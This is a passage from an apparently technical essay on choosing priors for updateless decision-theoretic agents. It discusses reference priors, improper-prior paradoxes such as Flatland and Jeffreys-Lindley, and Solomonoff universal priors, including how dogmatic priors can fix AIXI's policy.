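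The agent could give up the single prior and evaluate each policy with the reference prior for that policy's experiments. Suppose a ticket costs $0.40 and pays $1 if the first toss of a coin lands heads. If the agent's policy is to toss the coin a fixed number of times, it expects to gain 10 cents by buying the ticket. If its policy is to toss until it gets a set number of heads, the ticket isn't worth buying. The agent would therefore pay up to 10 cents to switch to a fixed number of tosses, even though the stopping rule can't affect the first toss. That seems clearly irrational. Expected utilities are comparable only if they use the same weights on the same worlds, so the agent needs a single prior.

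The second premise could fail for a statistician who receives a finished data set. For it to fail for an agent whose policy covers its whole future, someone else would have to choose all the agent's experiments, and whoever did so would also be choosing the prior. The agent could instead look for a plan that is best under its own reference prior, but there may be several such plans or none. Suppose the fixed-number plan pays $1 if the first toss lands heads, and the waiting plan always pays $0.40. Each plan then has the higher expected payoff under its own prior, so both qualify. If the payments are swapped, each plan has the lower expected payoff under its own prior, so neither does.

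The third premise follows from the definition of a reference prior. Treating everything the agent might ever observe as one experiment doesn't avoid it, because what the agent observes depends on its policy, so each policy gives a different experiment. The designers could pick one of these experiments as the standard and derive a definite prior from it, but they would need a reason for their choice. The criterion of maximal missing information can't justify that choice, because it compares priors for a given experiment.

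I find no premise here that an updateless agent could comfortably reject.

### A standard for reporting results

Demortier and colleagues defend reference priors against the objection about intentions. They explain that you construct a reference prior while designing the experiment, whereas the likelihood principle applies once you have the data. The prior is meant to approximate a consensus for communicating results, much like the international agreement Jeffreys suggested. When there are few data, they advise treating the results as preliminary and checking how much they change under other priors.

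Bernardo (2005), in *Reference Analysis*, uses "objective" only to mean that the analysis depends on nothing but the assumed model and the data. Bernardo also acknowledges that, under the foundational arguments for Bayesian statistics, scientists should form a single joint prior from the information they have.

This is a good defence of reference priors as a convention. Two physicists who report their measurements in the same way can have different priors for different experiments without contradicting themselves, and readers can substitute their own priors. But an updateless agent is choosing what to do rather than reporting a result. It weighs its policies before it has any data, which is when Demortier and colleagues' warning about small samples applies most strongly.

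### Looking for one prior for everything

Statisticians also sometimes need a single prior for many quantities, for example to make predictions. In *Overall Objective Priors*, Berger and colleagues explore three ways to find one:

- If every parameter has the same reference prior, use that.
- Otherwise, choose the quantities that matter and look for a prior whose posteriors are close, on average, to the separate reference posteriors. This is the *reference distance* method.
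- Or choose a family of proper priors with an adjustable setting, and find a reference prior for the setting. This is the *hierarchical* method.

The main example has 1,000 possible outcomes and only three observations, two of one outcome and one of another. Using the Jeffreys prior is like having already seen half an observation of each outcome, or 500 in all. After the three real observations, the two observed outcomes still have a total probability of only 0.008. The reference distance method instead adds about 1/1,000 of an observation to each outcome. The two observed outcomes then have probabilities of about 0.50 and 0.25, which is much more sensible.

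The new prior also treats all outcomes alike, so it wouldn't give each face of a die a probability of 1/2. But it builds in a strong assumption that, before any data, the first two observations have about a 50% chance of being the same, compared with 0.3% under the Jeffreys prior. A statistician can judge the prior by its posteriors, which are sensible, but an updateless agent might have to act on that 50%.

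Averaging several reference priors can be worse than choosing one. For two related measurements with unknown means, spreads and correlation, the ordinary average of two standard priors was worse than either prior alone. Berger and colleagues recommend the square root of the two priors' product instead.

*Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015) objects that the reference distance method depends on which quantities you include, so its result isn't really an overall prior. In their reply, *Rejoinder* (2015), Berger, Bernardo and Sun agree that the hierarchical method is better in this respect, though a suitable hierarchy isn't always available. After years of work on the problem, they had accepted that they would not find a general solution. They think there can probably never be an overall prior that is "optimal for everything", and that a reasonable one may be the best we can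 hope for.

These methods are designed to give reasonable posteriors about a limited set of quantities in one model. An updateless agent might accept a merely reasonable prior, but it needs that prior to give reasonable policies for every situation it might meet.

### When the data will run out

Bernardo's limit assumes that the experiment is repeated endlessly. *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues, 2017) instead maximises the expected information from the data you will actually collect. The prior that does this usually puts all its weight on a few separate points.

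For one toss of a coin, the best prior puts half its weight on θ = 0 and half on θ = 1, like the first prior in the table of expected information. For two tosses, you can work out by hand that it gives 15/34 to each extreme and 4/34 to a fair coin. As the number of tosses grows, more points appear between the extremes, and the prior approaches the Jeffreys prior.

This is because the optimal prior puts weight only on values of θ that maximize the divergence between the data θ would produce and the data you expect overall. With finite data, this divergence is a smooth curve in θ, which generally reaches its maximum at only a few points.

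Such a prior almost certainly excludes the true value of θ. Mattingly and colleagues don't consider this a flaw, because the prior's points are about as close together as the experiment can distinguish. They also acknowledge that a second experiment may require a new prior, which changes the posterior in a way that Bayes's rule doesn't describe. An updateless agent can't switch priors. If it adopts the one-toss prior, it gives no weight to a fair coin, however many tosses it later sees.

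Using the Jeffreys prior instead can be much worse when a model has many parameters. Abbott and Machta (2022), in *Far from Asymptopia*, studied a signal that is a sum of exponential decays, like the radiation from a mixture of isotopes. They kept the same 26 noisy measurements and increased the number of unknown decay rates from 1 to 26. With three rates, the Jeffreys prior gave a reasonable fit. With 26, it pulled the estimated signal more than 20 standard deviations away from the best fit, and the expected information fell below one bit. The extra rates barely affected the prior that was optimal for finite data.

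A simplified example from their paper, a long, thin cone in 26 dimensions, shows why. You can learn your position along the cone's length from the data, but not your position across its width. The Jeffreys prior spreads its weight evenly over the cone's volume, so the weight at distance t from the tip is proportional to t²⁵. The half nearer the tip gets only about one part in 67 million. The prior almost rules out that half without any evidence against it, because the cone is narrower there in 25 directions that you can't observe.

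The problem would disappear with enough data, but Abbott and Machta estimate that some realistic models would need about 10²⁰ repetitions. An updateless agent with the Jeffreys prior would make the same bad estimates as an updateful one, because their best policies agree in ordinary problems. The updateless agent could avoid these estimates by using the finite-data prior, but it would have to know in advance how much data it will collect, which depends on its policy.

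### A guarantee about codes

Expected information can also be interpreted in terms of coding, without appealing to ignorance. Suppose you design a code for data you haven't seen. An efficient code uses shorter strings for more probable data, about −log₂ q(x) bits for data x to which you give probability q(x). If the true parameter is θ, your code uses more bits on average than one designed by someone who knew θ. The average excess is the divergence D(p_θ‖q), where p_θ is the true distribution of the data.

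The expected information under a prior is the average of this excess over θ, when q is the prior's own prediction. The largest expected information you can get from any prior also equals the smallest worst-case excess you can get from any code:

$$\max_\pi G(\pi)=\min_q\max_\theta D(p_\theta\,\|\,q).$$

The prior that leaves the most to learn therefore also gives the code with the best guarantee. It is called *least favourable* because it concentrates on the parameter values that are hardest to prepare for. For two tosses of a coin, the worst-case excess is 1.09 bits under this prior, 1.42 under the Jeffreys prior and 1.58 under the flat prior.

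Clarke and Barron's result gives the Jeffreys prior a similar justification when data are plentiful, except near the edges of the parameter's range. The prior's excess for a coin that always lands heads stays about 1.2 bits higher than for coins well away from the extremes, however many times you toss.

This may be the best argument for giving an updateless agent a reference prior. The guarantee holds before any observation and for every θ in the model, so it doesn't rely on later evidence to correct the prior. But it limits code length, not the loss of money or utility, and it covers only the specified experiment. For a single toss, the prior split evenly between "always heads" and "always tails" gives the best possible guarantee, an excess of at most one bit. An agent that kept this prior for a second toss would risk $99 to win $1 by betting that the two tosses match. If the coin were fair,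 it would lose an average of $49.

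## Improper priors and the paradoxes they produce

An *improper prior* is a weighting whose total is infinite, so it can't be scaled to add up to 1. Examples are the weight 1/x for a quantity with no natural unit, the weight 1/σ for an unknown spread, and the flat weight over every possible value of a mean. Statisticians use improper priors routinely, mostly without trouble, because they only need the posterior, but an agent that ranks policies before learning needs the prior itself.

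### How an infinite total can give a finite posterior

Suppose you measure an unknown quantity θ, and the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Give every real number the same weight, and apply Bayes's rule as if the weights were probabilities:

$$\pi(\theta\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid\theta)\,\pi(\theta)}{\int p(x\mid t)\,\pi(t)\,dt}.$$

The integral is finite because the likelihood falls quickly enough on both sides of x. A measurement of 3 gives an ordinary posterior, a bell curve around 3. Multiplying all the weights by 10 would not change the posterior, because the 10 cancels.

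Lindqvist and Taraldsen (2017), in *On the proper treatment of improper distributions*, note that the usual proof of Bayes's rule covers only proper priors. The formula still gives a proper posterior whenever the integral of the likelihood times the prior is positive and finite, and they call this the "obvious excuse" for using it.

With an improper prior, the integral of the likelihood times the prior can be infinite, and then there is no posterior. In an example from Berger and colleagues, each measurement has an even chance of coming from a normal distribution centered at θ or from one centered at 0. However far θ is from 0, all the data could have come from the distribution centered at 0, so the likelihood never falls below a fixed positive number. Its integral under a flat prior is therefore infinite.

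### Why policies have no ranking

To rank policies, an agent must sum their losses over every world, weighted by the prior. In every world, the average squared error is 1 if the agent estimates θ by the measurement x and 2 if it uses x + 1. Under a flat prior, both policies have infinite Bayes risk.

In this case the agent can still see that the first policy is better in every world, but most choices involve a trade-off between worlds. If the worlds are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each has a weight of 1, then a policy that gains $1 in odd-numbered worlds and loses $1 in even-numbered ones has a total of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which never settles. If you reorder the sum to take two even-numbered worlds for every odd-numbered one, the total falls without limit. Rescaling the weights doesn't help, because they sum to infinity and no constant can make them sum to 1.

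The agent can still compare two policies if they differ only in worlds whose combined weight is finite. But policies that cover the agent's whole future will usually differ in worlds whose combined weight is infinite. The equivalence between choosing policies and choosing acts also no longer holds, because it relies on changing the order of summation in a sum that now has no definite value.

### Flatland

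In 1976 the statistician Mervyn Stone published an example in which acting on the posterior, whatever the data, is a mistake in every possible world. A four-sided die has faces labelled a, b, a⁻¹ and b⁻¹. Someone tosses it many times and writes down the results, erasing any letter and its inverse that end up side by side, so a, b, b⁻¹ becomes a. The remaining letters form a path, which you don't see. The person then tosses the die once more, applies the same rule, and shows you the new path. You have to guess whether the last toss lengthened or shortened the path.

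Unless the hidden path was empty, exactly one of the four faces would have shortened it, so the chance of extension was 3/4. Now suppose you give every possible path the same prior weight. Four hidden paths could have led to the path you see: that path without its last letter, and three paths one letter longer. Each had a 1/4 chance of producing what you see, so each has a posterior probability of 1/4. Only the shorter one involves an extension, so the posterior probability of extension is 1/4.

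An agent with this prior would accept $0.30 for a ticket that pays $1 if the last toss extended the path. Whatever path it sees, its posterior expected gain is $0.05, or $0.30 if that path is empty. But it loses $0.45 on average whatever the hidden path was, or $0.70 if the hidden path was empty.

This can't happen with a proper prior. The overall probability of extension must be the same whether you average over the hidden paths or the paths you might see, so it can't be at least 3/4 by one calculation and at most 1/4 by the other. Druilhet (2015) notes in *On the Flatland paradox and limiting arguments* that the same sum is infinite with the flat prior.

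Druilhet attributes the paradox to how quickly the number of paths grows with length. There are 4 × 3^(ℓ−1) paths of length ℓ, so each extra letter triples the number. For any observed length, the flat prior therefore gives the hidden paths one letter longer nine times the total weight of those one letter shorter. This changes the odds from 3 to 1 in favour of extension to 3 to 1 against.

Suppose you make the prior proper by excluding paths longer than some large M. The best policy is now to sell the ticket unless the path you see has length M or M + 1, because the last toss must have extended a path of either length.

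| Length of hidden path | Prior probability (approximate) | Average gain from the policy |
|---|---|---|
| M | 2/3 | +$0.075 |
| M − 1 | 2/9 | +$0.075 |
| M − 2 or less | 1/9 | −$0.45 |

The policy gains about 1.7 cents on average, so the agent is no longer inconsistent. But it gains only at the two longest lengths and still loses at all the others. If you set M at a million to be safe and the real path has a few hundred letters, you lose 45 cents per ticket. Druilhet concludes that the paradox comes from the choice of a flat prior and not directly from its infinite total.

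Druilhet's remedy spreads the weight evenly over lengths, then evenly over the paths of each length. This prior is also improper, but its posterior probability of extension is 3/4 for any path of two or more letters. If you cut it off at M, the longest lengths get very little of the weight, so the cut-off hardly matters. The remedy does require you to choose length as the quantity over which to spread the weight evenly.

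Jaynes explains the paradox differently in *Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (1994), a draft chapter of his textbook. He argues that the figures of 3/4 and 1/4 rest on different prior information, because one is derived by taking all sequences of tosses as equally likely and the other by taking all hidden paths as equally likely. Under the first assumption, if you know that there were n tosses and see a path of length y, the probability that the last toss shortened it is about (n − y)/(2(n − 1)). With 40 tosses and a path of 20 letters, that is 0.26. Druilhet replies that the number of tosses is a distraction, because the paradox remains if you restate the example so that only the final toss can erase anything, which makes the length of the hidden path equal to the number of tosses.

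### Three or more means

Flatland is a strange place, but a flat prior can also lead to a policy that is beaten everywhere in one of the most ordinary problems in statistics. Suppose you measure several unrelated quantities, each with an error of standard deviation 1, and want the smallest total squared error. With flat priors, the best estimate after any data is simply the list of measurements. Charles Stein proved in 1956 that with three or more quantities, some other estimate has a lower average error whatever the true values are. In 1961 he and Willard James gave a formula for one. With p quantities and measurements x₁, …, x_p, you multiply every measurement by

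$$1-\frac{p-2}{x_1^2+\dots+x_p^2}.$$

For example, if you measure 1, 2 and 2, you multiply each by 8/9. With three quantities, the flat-prior estimate has an average total error of 3 in every world. The James-Stein estimate has an average total error of 2 if all the true values are zero. Its advantage shrinks towards nothing as the true values move away from zero, but never disappears. The result also holds if you pull the measurements towards any other fixed point.

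A policy that is best under a proper prior can't be beaten in this way if its Bayes risk is finite, because a rival that did better in every world would also do better on average. For example, take ten quantities, each with a normal prior centered on zero with variance 99. The best estimate multiplies every measurement by 0.99. Averaged over that prior, its error is 9.90, compared with 9.92 for James-Stein and 10 for the raw measurements. This removes the paradox, but the estimate now depends on the width of the prior. With a prior variance of 1, you would halve every measurement, and if all ten true values were 10, your average error would be 252.5.

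A proper prior isn't enough to prevent these paradoxes. *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors* (Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié, 2026) discusses an old example of estimating a quantity θ from a noisy observation x, with a prior weight of e^(aθ). The posterior's best estimate is x + a, which has an average squared error of 1 + a² in every world, while x alone has an error of 1. The paper shows that a proper prior, obtained by dividing the original by e^(θ²/2), leads to the same bad estimate if the loss is multiplied by that factor. The new prior makes distant worlds improbable, but the new loss raises the stakes there to match. As in the exchange between belief and care, the best estimate depends only on the product of the two. An updateless agent therefore needs the product of prior and stakes to have a finite total, and a proper prior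 guarantees that only if the stakes are bounded.

### The marginalization paradox

In 1973, Philip Dawid, Stone and James Zidek described another problem, in which two statisticians get different answers from what looks like the same evidence. Lindqvist and Taraldsen work through a simple case. Two machines break down at random, after times X and Y measured on a clock of unknown speed. On average, Y is θ times as long as X, where θ is either 1 or 4, with probability 1/2 each.

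The second statistician uses only the ratio z = Y/X, which doesn't depend on the speed of the clock. The likelihood of z is θ/(θ + z)². At z = 2, the likelihood is 1/9 for both values of θ, so the second statistician's probability stays at 1/2.

The first statistician uses both times and needs a prior for φ, the rate at which the second machine breaks down in clock units. With a flat prior on φ, the posterior for θ is proportional to its prior times θ/(θ + z)³. When the ratio z is 2, this factor is 1/27 for θ = 1 and 1/54 for θ = 4, so θ = 1 has probability 2/3. This answer also depends only on the ratio, so it seems the first statistician could have discarded everything else and should agree with the second.

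Stone, Dawid and Zidek side with the second statistician in a later comment, *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology?*, and offer to bet against the first, using a computer to draw θ and the ratio. Suppose the first statistician pays $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if θ = 1. Among draws with a ratio close to 2, the ticket wins about half the time, so the first statistician loses about 10 cents per ticket on average.

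Jaynes replied in *Paradoxes of Probability Theory* that the two statisticians are solving different problems, because only the first uses prior information about φ. Under any proper prior for φ, the first statistician's answer depends on the times themselves as well as their ratio, so nobody would expect the second to reproduce it. Jaynes also observed that the two agree if the weight on φ is 1/φ, and took this as further evidence that 1/φ represents complete ignorance of a scale. Lindqvist and Taraldsen think the agreement is more like a coincidence. They argue that neither statistician may condition on the ratio alone, because under both of these priors every range of ratios has infinite weight.

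Jaynes is right that a proper prior removes the contradiction, but that doesn't make the first statistician's answer of 2/3 correct in general. Suppose φ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 500, a cut-off that Lindqvist and Taraldsen also use. With a ratio of 2, the probability that θ = 1 is 0.67 if the first machine lasts for one unit of time, but 0.40 if it lasts for a thousandth of a unit. Under this prior, the probability of a lifetime of one unit or more is only about 1 in 800. The flat prior's answer is therefore accurate mainly for data that are very unlikely under the truncated prior.

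In an earlier paper, *The marginalization paradox does not imply inconsistency for improper priors*, Wallstrom located the error in the first statistician's last step. Getting from "this answer depends only on the ratio" to "this is the answer given the ratio" requires dividing infinity by infinity and treating the result as 1. Wallstrom concluded that the paradox doesn't prove improper priors inconsistent, since arithmetic always fails if you cancel infinities. This still leaves open what improper priors mean.

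### Limits of proper priors

Jaynes and his critics agreed that an improper prior only makes sense as a limit of proper ones. Wallstrom (2007) argues in *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law* that their dispute arose because they used different kinds of limit. Jaynes fixed the data and let the prior widen. This *pointwise limit* recovers the formal posterior for practically any improper prior, including the flat one in Flatland. Stone instead averaged the error over the data expected under each proper prior, and required that average to shrink to zero. Wallstrom calls this a *probability limit*.

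The prior e^(aθ) shows how the pointwise limit and the probability limit can differ. You can approximate it by a series of bell curves with mean na and variance n. Take a = 1 and n = 10,000. Near zero, the bell curve rises almost exactly like e^θ, so a measurement x near zero gives a posterior centred close to x + 1, which is the pointwise limit. But under this bell curve, you would expect a measurement within a few hundred of 10,000, and there the posterior is centred close to x, which is the probability limit.

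Averaging over the expected data is the right test for an agent that chooses policies. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be the average, over that data, of the largest difference between the probabilities that the formal and proper posteriors assign to any event. Acting on the formal posterior then raises the Bayes risk under the proper prior by at most 2ε. This bound applies to ordinary problems, where the environment doesn't respond to the policy.

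Probability limits also remove the marginalization paradox, but Wallstrom finds strong evidence that they rarely exist, and they apparently don't exist for many problems with several related measurements. They do exist for a single unknown location or scale, which may be why improper priors seem harmless in simple problems.

The *permissibility* condition for reference priors is a test of the same kind. Berger and colleagues illustrate it with an unknown whole number θ and an observation x that is equally likely to be 2θ, 2θ + 1 or θ/2 rounded down. A flat prior gives the set {2x, 2x + 1} a posterior probability of 2/3, but whatever the value of θ, the set contains it only a third of the time. The flat prior therefore fails the test, while a prior proportional to 1/θ passes.

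Berger and colleagues suspected from such examples that permissibility rules out Flatland-style conflicts, and Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié proved it in October 2026. They define *strong inconsistency* as a fixed gap by which an event's lowest posterior probability, over all possible data, exceeds its highest probability in any world. When an event has such a gap, the formal posterior differs from any proper prior's posterior by at least that much, on average over the data the proper prior predicts. In Flatland the gap is 1/2, and the average difference for the truncated prior approaches 1/2 as M grows, so no proper prior can do better than this limit.

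They also found two limits to the protection. One is *weak inconsistency*, where the posterior probability of an event is always higher than its chance in any world, but the gap can be arbitrarily small. For example, if a measurement of θ has standard error 1 and the prior weight is 1 + e^θ, the posterior probability that θ is above the measurement is always more than 1/2, although the chance is exactly 1/2 in every world. This prior is permissible, yet an agent that used it to bet at even odds would always expect a profit but would break even on average in every world.

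The test's other limit is that its result can depend on where you cut the prior off. Berger and colleagues suspected that if one series of widening ranges passes the test, all of them do. The weight 1 + e^θ is a counterexample, because it passes with ranges from −e^(2n) to n but fails with ranges from −n to n. At n = 10, the probability that θ is positive is about 0.00005 with the first range and 0.9995 with the second. Both series lead to the same formal posterior for any fixed measurement, but an updateless agent would give worlds where θ is positive almost no weight under the first series and almost all the weight under the second.

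### Finitely additive probability

Bruno de Finetti proposed changing the rules of probability instead. Under the standard rules, the probabilities of infinitely many separate cases must add up to the probability that one of them is true. If you require this only for finitely many cases, you can give every whole number a probability of 0 and still give the full set a probability of 1. Jaynes objected in *Paradoxes of Probability Theory* that this amounts to believing infinitely many zeros can add up to one.

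The one benefit of the change for an agent that chooses policies is that every policy has a finite expected value, as long as utilities are bounded. If the agent calculates the value of always selling the Flatland ticket by averaging over hidden paths, it gets −$0.45 and refuses to sell. But acting on posteriors can still be a bad policy, because the theory allows an event to have a probability of at most 1/4 given anything the agent might see and at least 3/4 given any hidden path.

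The drawback is that such a prior can give no weight to any particular world. Suppose a policy loses $1 million in each of the first billion worlds and gains one cent in every other world. If each world has probability zero, the first billion together also have probability zero. The policy's expected value is then one cent, even though an agent in world 12 would lose $1 million and have good reason to object to the policy.

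Finite additivity doesn't justify any particular improper prior either. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié showed earlier that if a sequence of proper priors has both finitely additive limits and an improper limit, then for any improper prior there is another sequence that converges to it and has the same finitely additive limits. The finitely additive limit describes how the weight escapes to infinity, while the improper limit describes relative weights within the space.

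### The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox

Making a prior very wide but still proper is often a safe way to estimate a quantity. It can be a terrible way to test whether the quantity is exactly zero. Suppose you give probability 1/2 to the *null hypothesis* that an effect is zero. If it isn't zero, your prior for its size is a bell curve around zero. Let k be the variance of that bell curve divided by the sampling variance of the mean you measure, and let z be the measured mean divided by its standard error. The *Bayes factor* in favour of the null, which is the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses gave to the data, is

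$$B=\sqrt{1+k}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{k}{1+k}\right).$$

A z of 1.96 is just enough for a conventional test to reject the null at the 5% level. The last column of the table gives the z at which the evidence begins to count against the null.

| k | Bayes factor for the null at z = 1.96 | Posterior probability of the null | z needed to favour an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 1.18 |
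| 41.6 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.96 |
| 10,000 | 14.7 | 0.94 | 3.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 146 | 0.99 | 3.72 |

Jeffreys noticed this conflict with conventional tests before Dennis Lindley presented it as a paradox in 1957. Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, stresses that Bayesians can also disagree with each other about the same data. With 50 observations and a z-statistic of 2, the Bayes factor favours an effect if the prior standard deviation is 0.8 and the null if it is 1.5, and a scientist could defend either prior.

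Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, sees nothing paradoxical in the mathematics. As the prior widens, it puts almost no weight on effects near the data, so the null becomes the better explanation by default. Robert takes this as a reason to prohibit improper priors when testing an exact value. With a flat prior on the effect, the arbitrary constant that usually cancels no longer does, because it scales the alternative but not the null. If the null has a weight of 1 and the alternative has a weight of 1 per standard error, a z of 1.96 leaves the null with a posterior probability of 0.06. Reducing the alternative's weight to 0.01 per standard error raises that probability to 0.85. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) notes more generally that improper priors often work well for estimation but distort comparisons between models of different dimensions.

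More data helps an agent that learns. If the agent in the case with k = 10,000 collects four times as much data and measures the same effect, z rises to 3.92 and k to 40,000, and the odds go from 15 to 1 for the null to 11 to 1 against it. An updateless agent would respond to this evidence in the same way in an ordinary problem, but the width of the prior determines which results will count as an effect before the data arrive.

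### Where to cut the prior off

With a proper prior and bounded stakes, every policy has a finite value, no other policy does better in every world than the one with the highest value, and the Bayes factor has no arbitrary constant. The choice of where to cut off the prior still matters, but how much depends on the problem. It barely affects the estimate of a single mean from a measurement far from the edges, but it makes a large difference in Flatland and the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox, even to an agent that updates. Berger and colleagues describe a problem with very large measurement errors in which the flat prior isn't permissible, and suggest that a statistician may need to work out the true bounds in that case.

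An updateless agent may need true bounds even where a statistician wouldn't. Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere from −M to M, and an accurate measurement shows that it is 3. An agent that updates will reach practically the same posterior with M = 50 as with M = 5,000. Now Omega makes two offers, each to an agent whose policy it can predict:

- It asks for $100 because θ is outside the range from −1 to 1. Had θ been inside, it would have paid $10,000 to an agent that pays in the other case.
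- It asks for $200 because θ is within 10 of zero. Had θ been further away, it would have paid as many dollars as the distance from zero, on the same condition.

| | Value of paying on the first offer | Value of paying on the second offer |
|---|---|---|
| M = 50 | +$102 | −$16 |
| M = 5,000 | −$98 | about +$2,500 |

The agent with M = 50 accepts the first offer and refuses the second, and the one with M = 5,000 does the opposite. Choosing a wide range as a precaution makes an updateless agent give less weight to worlds near zero and more to those far from zero with large stakes.

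## Universal priors over computable worlds

Before it learns anything, an agent may not know enough to decide how far a flat prior should extend. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that needs no such limit. It covers every pattern that a computer could produce, and its weights shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

### Weighing programs by their length

You first code everything the agent might observe as a string of 0s and 1s. You also choose a *universal Turing machine* U, an idealised computer that can imitate any other computer once it has read the right opening instructions. Now imagine writing a program for U by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Any particular program of ℓ bits has probability 2^(−ℓ). The *Solomonoff prior* gives a string x the probability that U's output starts with x:

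$$P_U(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ starts with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The sum counts each program only up to the bit at which it has produced x. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) considers ten zeros in a row. A two-line Python program prints zeros forever, while printing ten zeros and then only ones takes six lines. On a machine that resembles Python, the prior therefore gives another zero a higher probability than a one.

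Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities of the possible next bits can add up to less than 1. You can rescale them, or treat the missing part as the probability that the string ends. An updateless agent can also apply the weights 2^(−ℓ) directly to Dai's list of programs that the world might be.

The prior's main guarantee has a short proof, which Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, sets out. Let M be any other machine, and suppose U behaves like M after reading a certain c bits. A share 2^(−c) of U's random programs begin with those bits, so for every string x

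$$P_U(x)\ge 2^{-c}P_M(x),\qquad\text{and so}\qquad -\log_2P_U(x)\le -\log_2P_M(x)+c.$$

The first inequality is called *dominance*. In the second, −log₂P(x) is the total logarithmic loss from predicting x one bit at a time. If a forecasting rule takes 100 bits to describe, the Solomonoff prior's total loss will never exceed that rule's by more than 100 bits. Over a million predictions, the excess averages at most 0.0001 bits per prediction.

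This looks like an answer to most of the trouble with default priors. Nobody has to supply a model, an experiment or a list of equally likely cases, and the prior learns any computable pattern. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* lists it as a "catch-all" source of objective priors. With bounded utilities, every policy has a finite value. (Without a bound this can fail, because a short program can describe an enormous reward.)

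The prior is also nearly invariant under redescription. If a k-bit program converts the sides of cubes into volumes and back, switching between the two descriptions changes each weight by at most a factor of about 2^k. This bound is too loose to settle whether to buy the 30-cent ticket on a small cube, because the probabilities given by indifference over sides (1/2) and indifference over volumes (1/8) differ by a factor of only 2^2.

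The guarantee doesn't depend on favouring short programs. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, shows that if you mix any list of forecasting rules and give each rule i any positive weight w(i), your total loss exceeds that rule's by at most −log₂w(i). Sterkenburg therefore questions what the preference for simplicity adds, and points out that treating the world as computable is itself an assumption about nature.

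### Seven bits

There are infinitely many universal machines, and each has its own Solomonoff prior. Suppose V can imitate U after reading a bits, and U can imitate V after reading b bits. Then for every string x

$$2^{-a}P_U(x)\le P_V(x)\le 2^{b}P_U(x).$$

The two priors are therefore equivalent in Kosoy's sense. *Realism about the external world (2026)* reports that theorists consider the choice of machine largely insignificant for this reason and prove only theorems that hold whichever machine you use.

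Switching machines can still multiply the odds between two worlds by up to 2^c, where c = a + b. An agent that predicts can make up for this with more data. If the true hypothesis starts out 2^7 times less probable than a rival, the two become equally probable after seven observations to which the true hypothesis assigned probability 1 and the rival assigned 1/2.

In counterfactual mugging, the agent pays if its prior probability of heads is above 1/101. The programs for the heads world and the tails world can be equally long on one machine, while the heads program is longer on another.

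| Extra bits in the heads program | Prior probability of heads | Value of the paying policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | +$4,950 |
| 3 | 1/9 | +$1,022 |
| 6 | 1/65 | +$55 |
| 7 | 1/129 | −$22 |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | about −$100 |

Seven bits, about as much as one typed character, are enough to reverse the decision, and no later evidence will change it back.

Real programming languages differ by far more than this. Xu's essay on manipulating the prior, discussed below, reports that the shortest program for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, takes from 6 to 96 bytes depending on the language, a difference of 720 bits. This difference would cancel if all other programs grew by the same amount, but there is no reason to expect that.

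You can also build a machine to favour a world of your choice. Let V print the tails world if its program starts with 1. If the program starts with 0, V runs the rest as U would. V can then do everything U can, with programs one bit longer. But if the heads and tails worlds each had a weight of 2^(−1000) on U, the odds against heads on V are about 2^1000 to 1. Sterkenburg notes that if you fix a string and then choose two machines, the ratio between the probabilities they give it can be "literally anything".

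One way to exclude V is to require short translations in both directions between any acceptable machine and a reference machine. U needs about 1,000 bits to imitate V, so V would fail. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, object that someone then has to choose the reference machine. They also describe Markus Müller's attempt to find natural machines by looking at how easily universal machines imitate one another. Müller wanted a stable long-run distribution over machines, but none exists.

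Averaging over all the machines doesn't avoid the choice. Young proves that any such weighted average is itself the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine, and which one depends on the weights.

### A prior that enforces any policy

The choice of machine can also ruin the behaviour of an agent that updates, if the agent has to act as well as predict. AIXI is an ideal agent that assigns a prior weight to every computable environment and chooses actions to maximise its expected reward. Leike and Hutter constructed such priors that make it behave absurdly.

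Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Take any universal prior ξ and any computable policy π, however silly. Now add an environment ν, which behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward for ever after the agent first departs from π. Leike and Hutter's *dogmatic prior* mixes the two:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

This still gives every computable environment some weight, so it is a universal prior. As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, and nothing it sees can change the odds between them. With ε = 0.01, ν permanently has about 99% of the weight. Departing from π can then be worth at most

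$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\approx0.0099,$$

because it earns nothing in ν. The agent therefore sticks to π whenever ξ predicts that π will earn an average of more than 0.01. In one of their examples, the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. AIXI would follow π, although guessing at random would earn more.

The distortion can again be small when measured in bits. Leike and Hutter calculate that if ε is 0.01, the machine behind this prior needs at most seven extra bits to imitate the original one. The number of extra bits the original machine needs to imitate this one depends mainly on the length of π's description.

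An updateless agent with the same prior would also follow π. Nothing in these environments reads the agent's policy in advance, so AIXI already follows the policy with the highest *ex ante* value. According to *From AGI to ASI (2026)*, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under that prior. Every policy that a dogmatic prior enforces is optimal in the same sense.

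A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal when the environments include all the computable ones. Suppose a rival does better than π somewhere. The two must then act differently after some shared history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent does what π does and 0 forever if it doesn't. The rival does worse than π there, so it doesn't do at least as well in every environment. We therefore can't use Pareto optimality to reject bad policies without a prior, as we could reject the raw measurements because the James-Stein estimate was better in every world.

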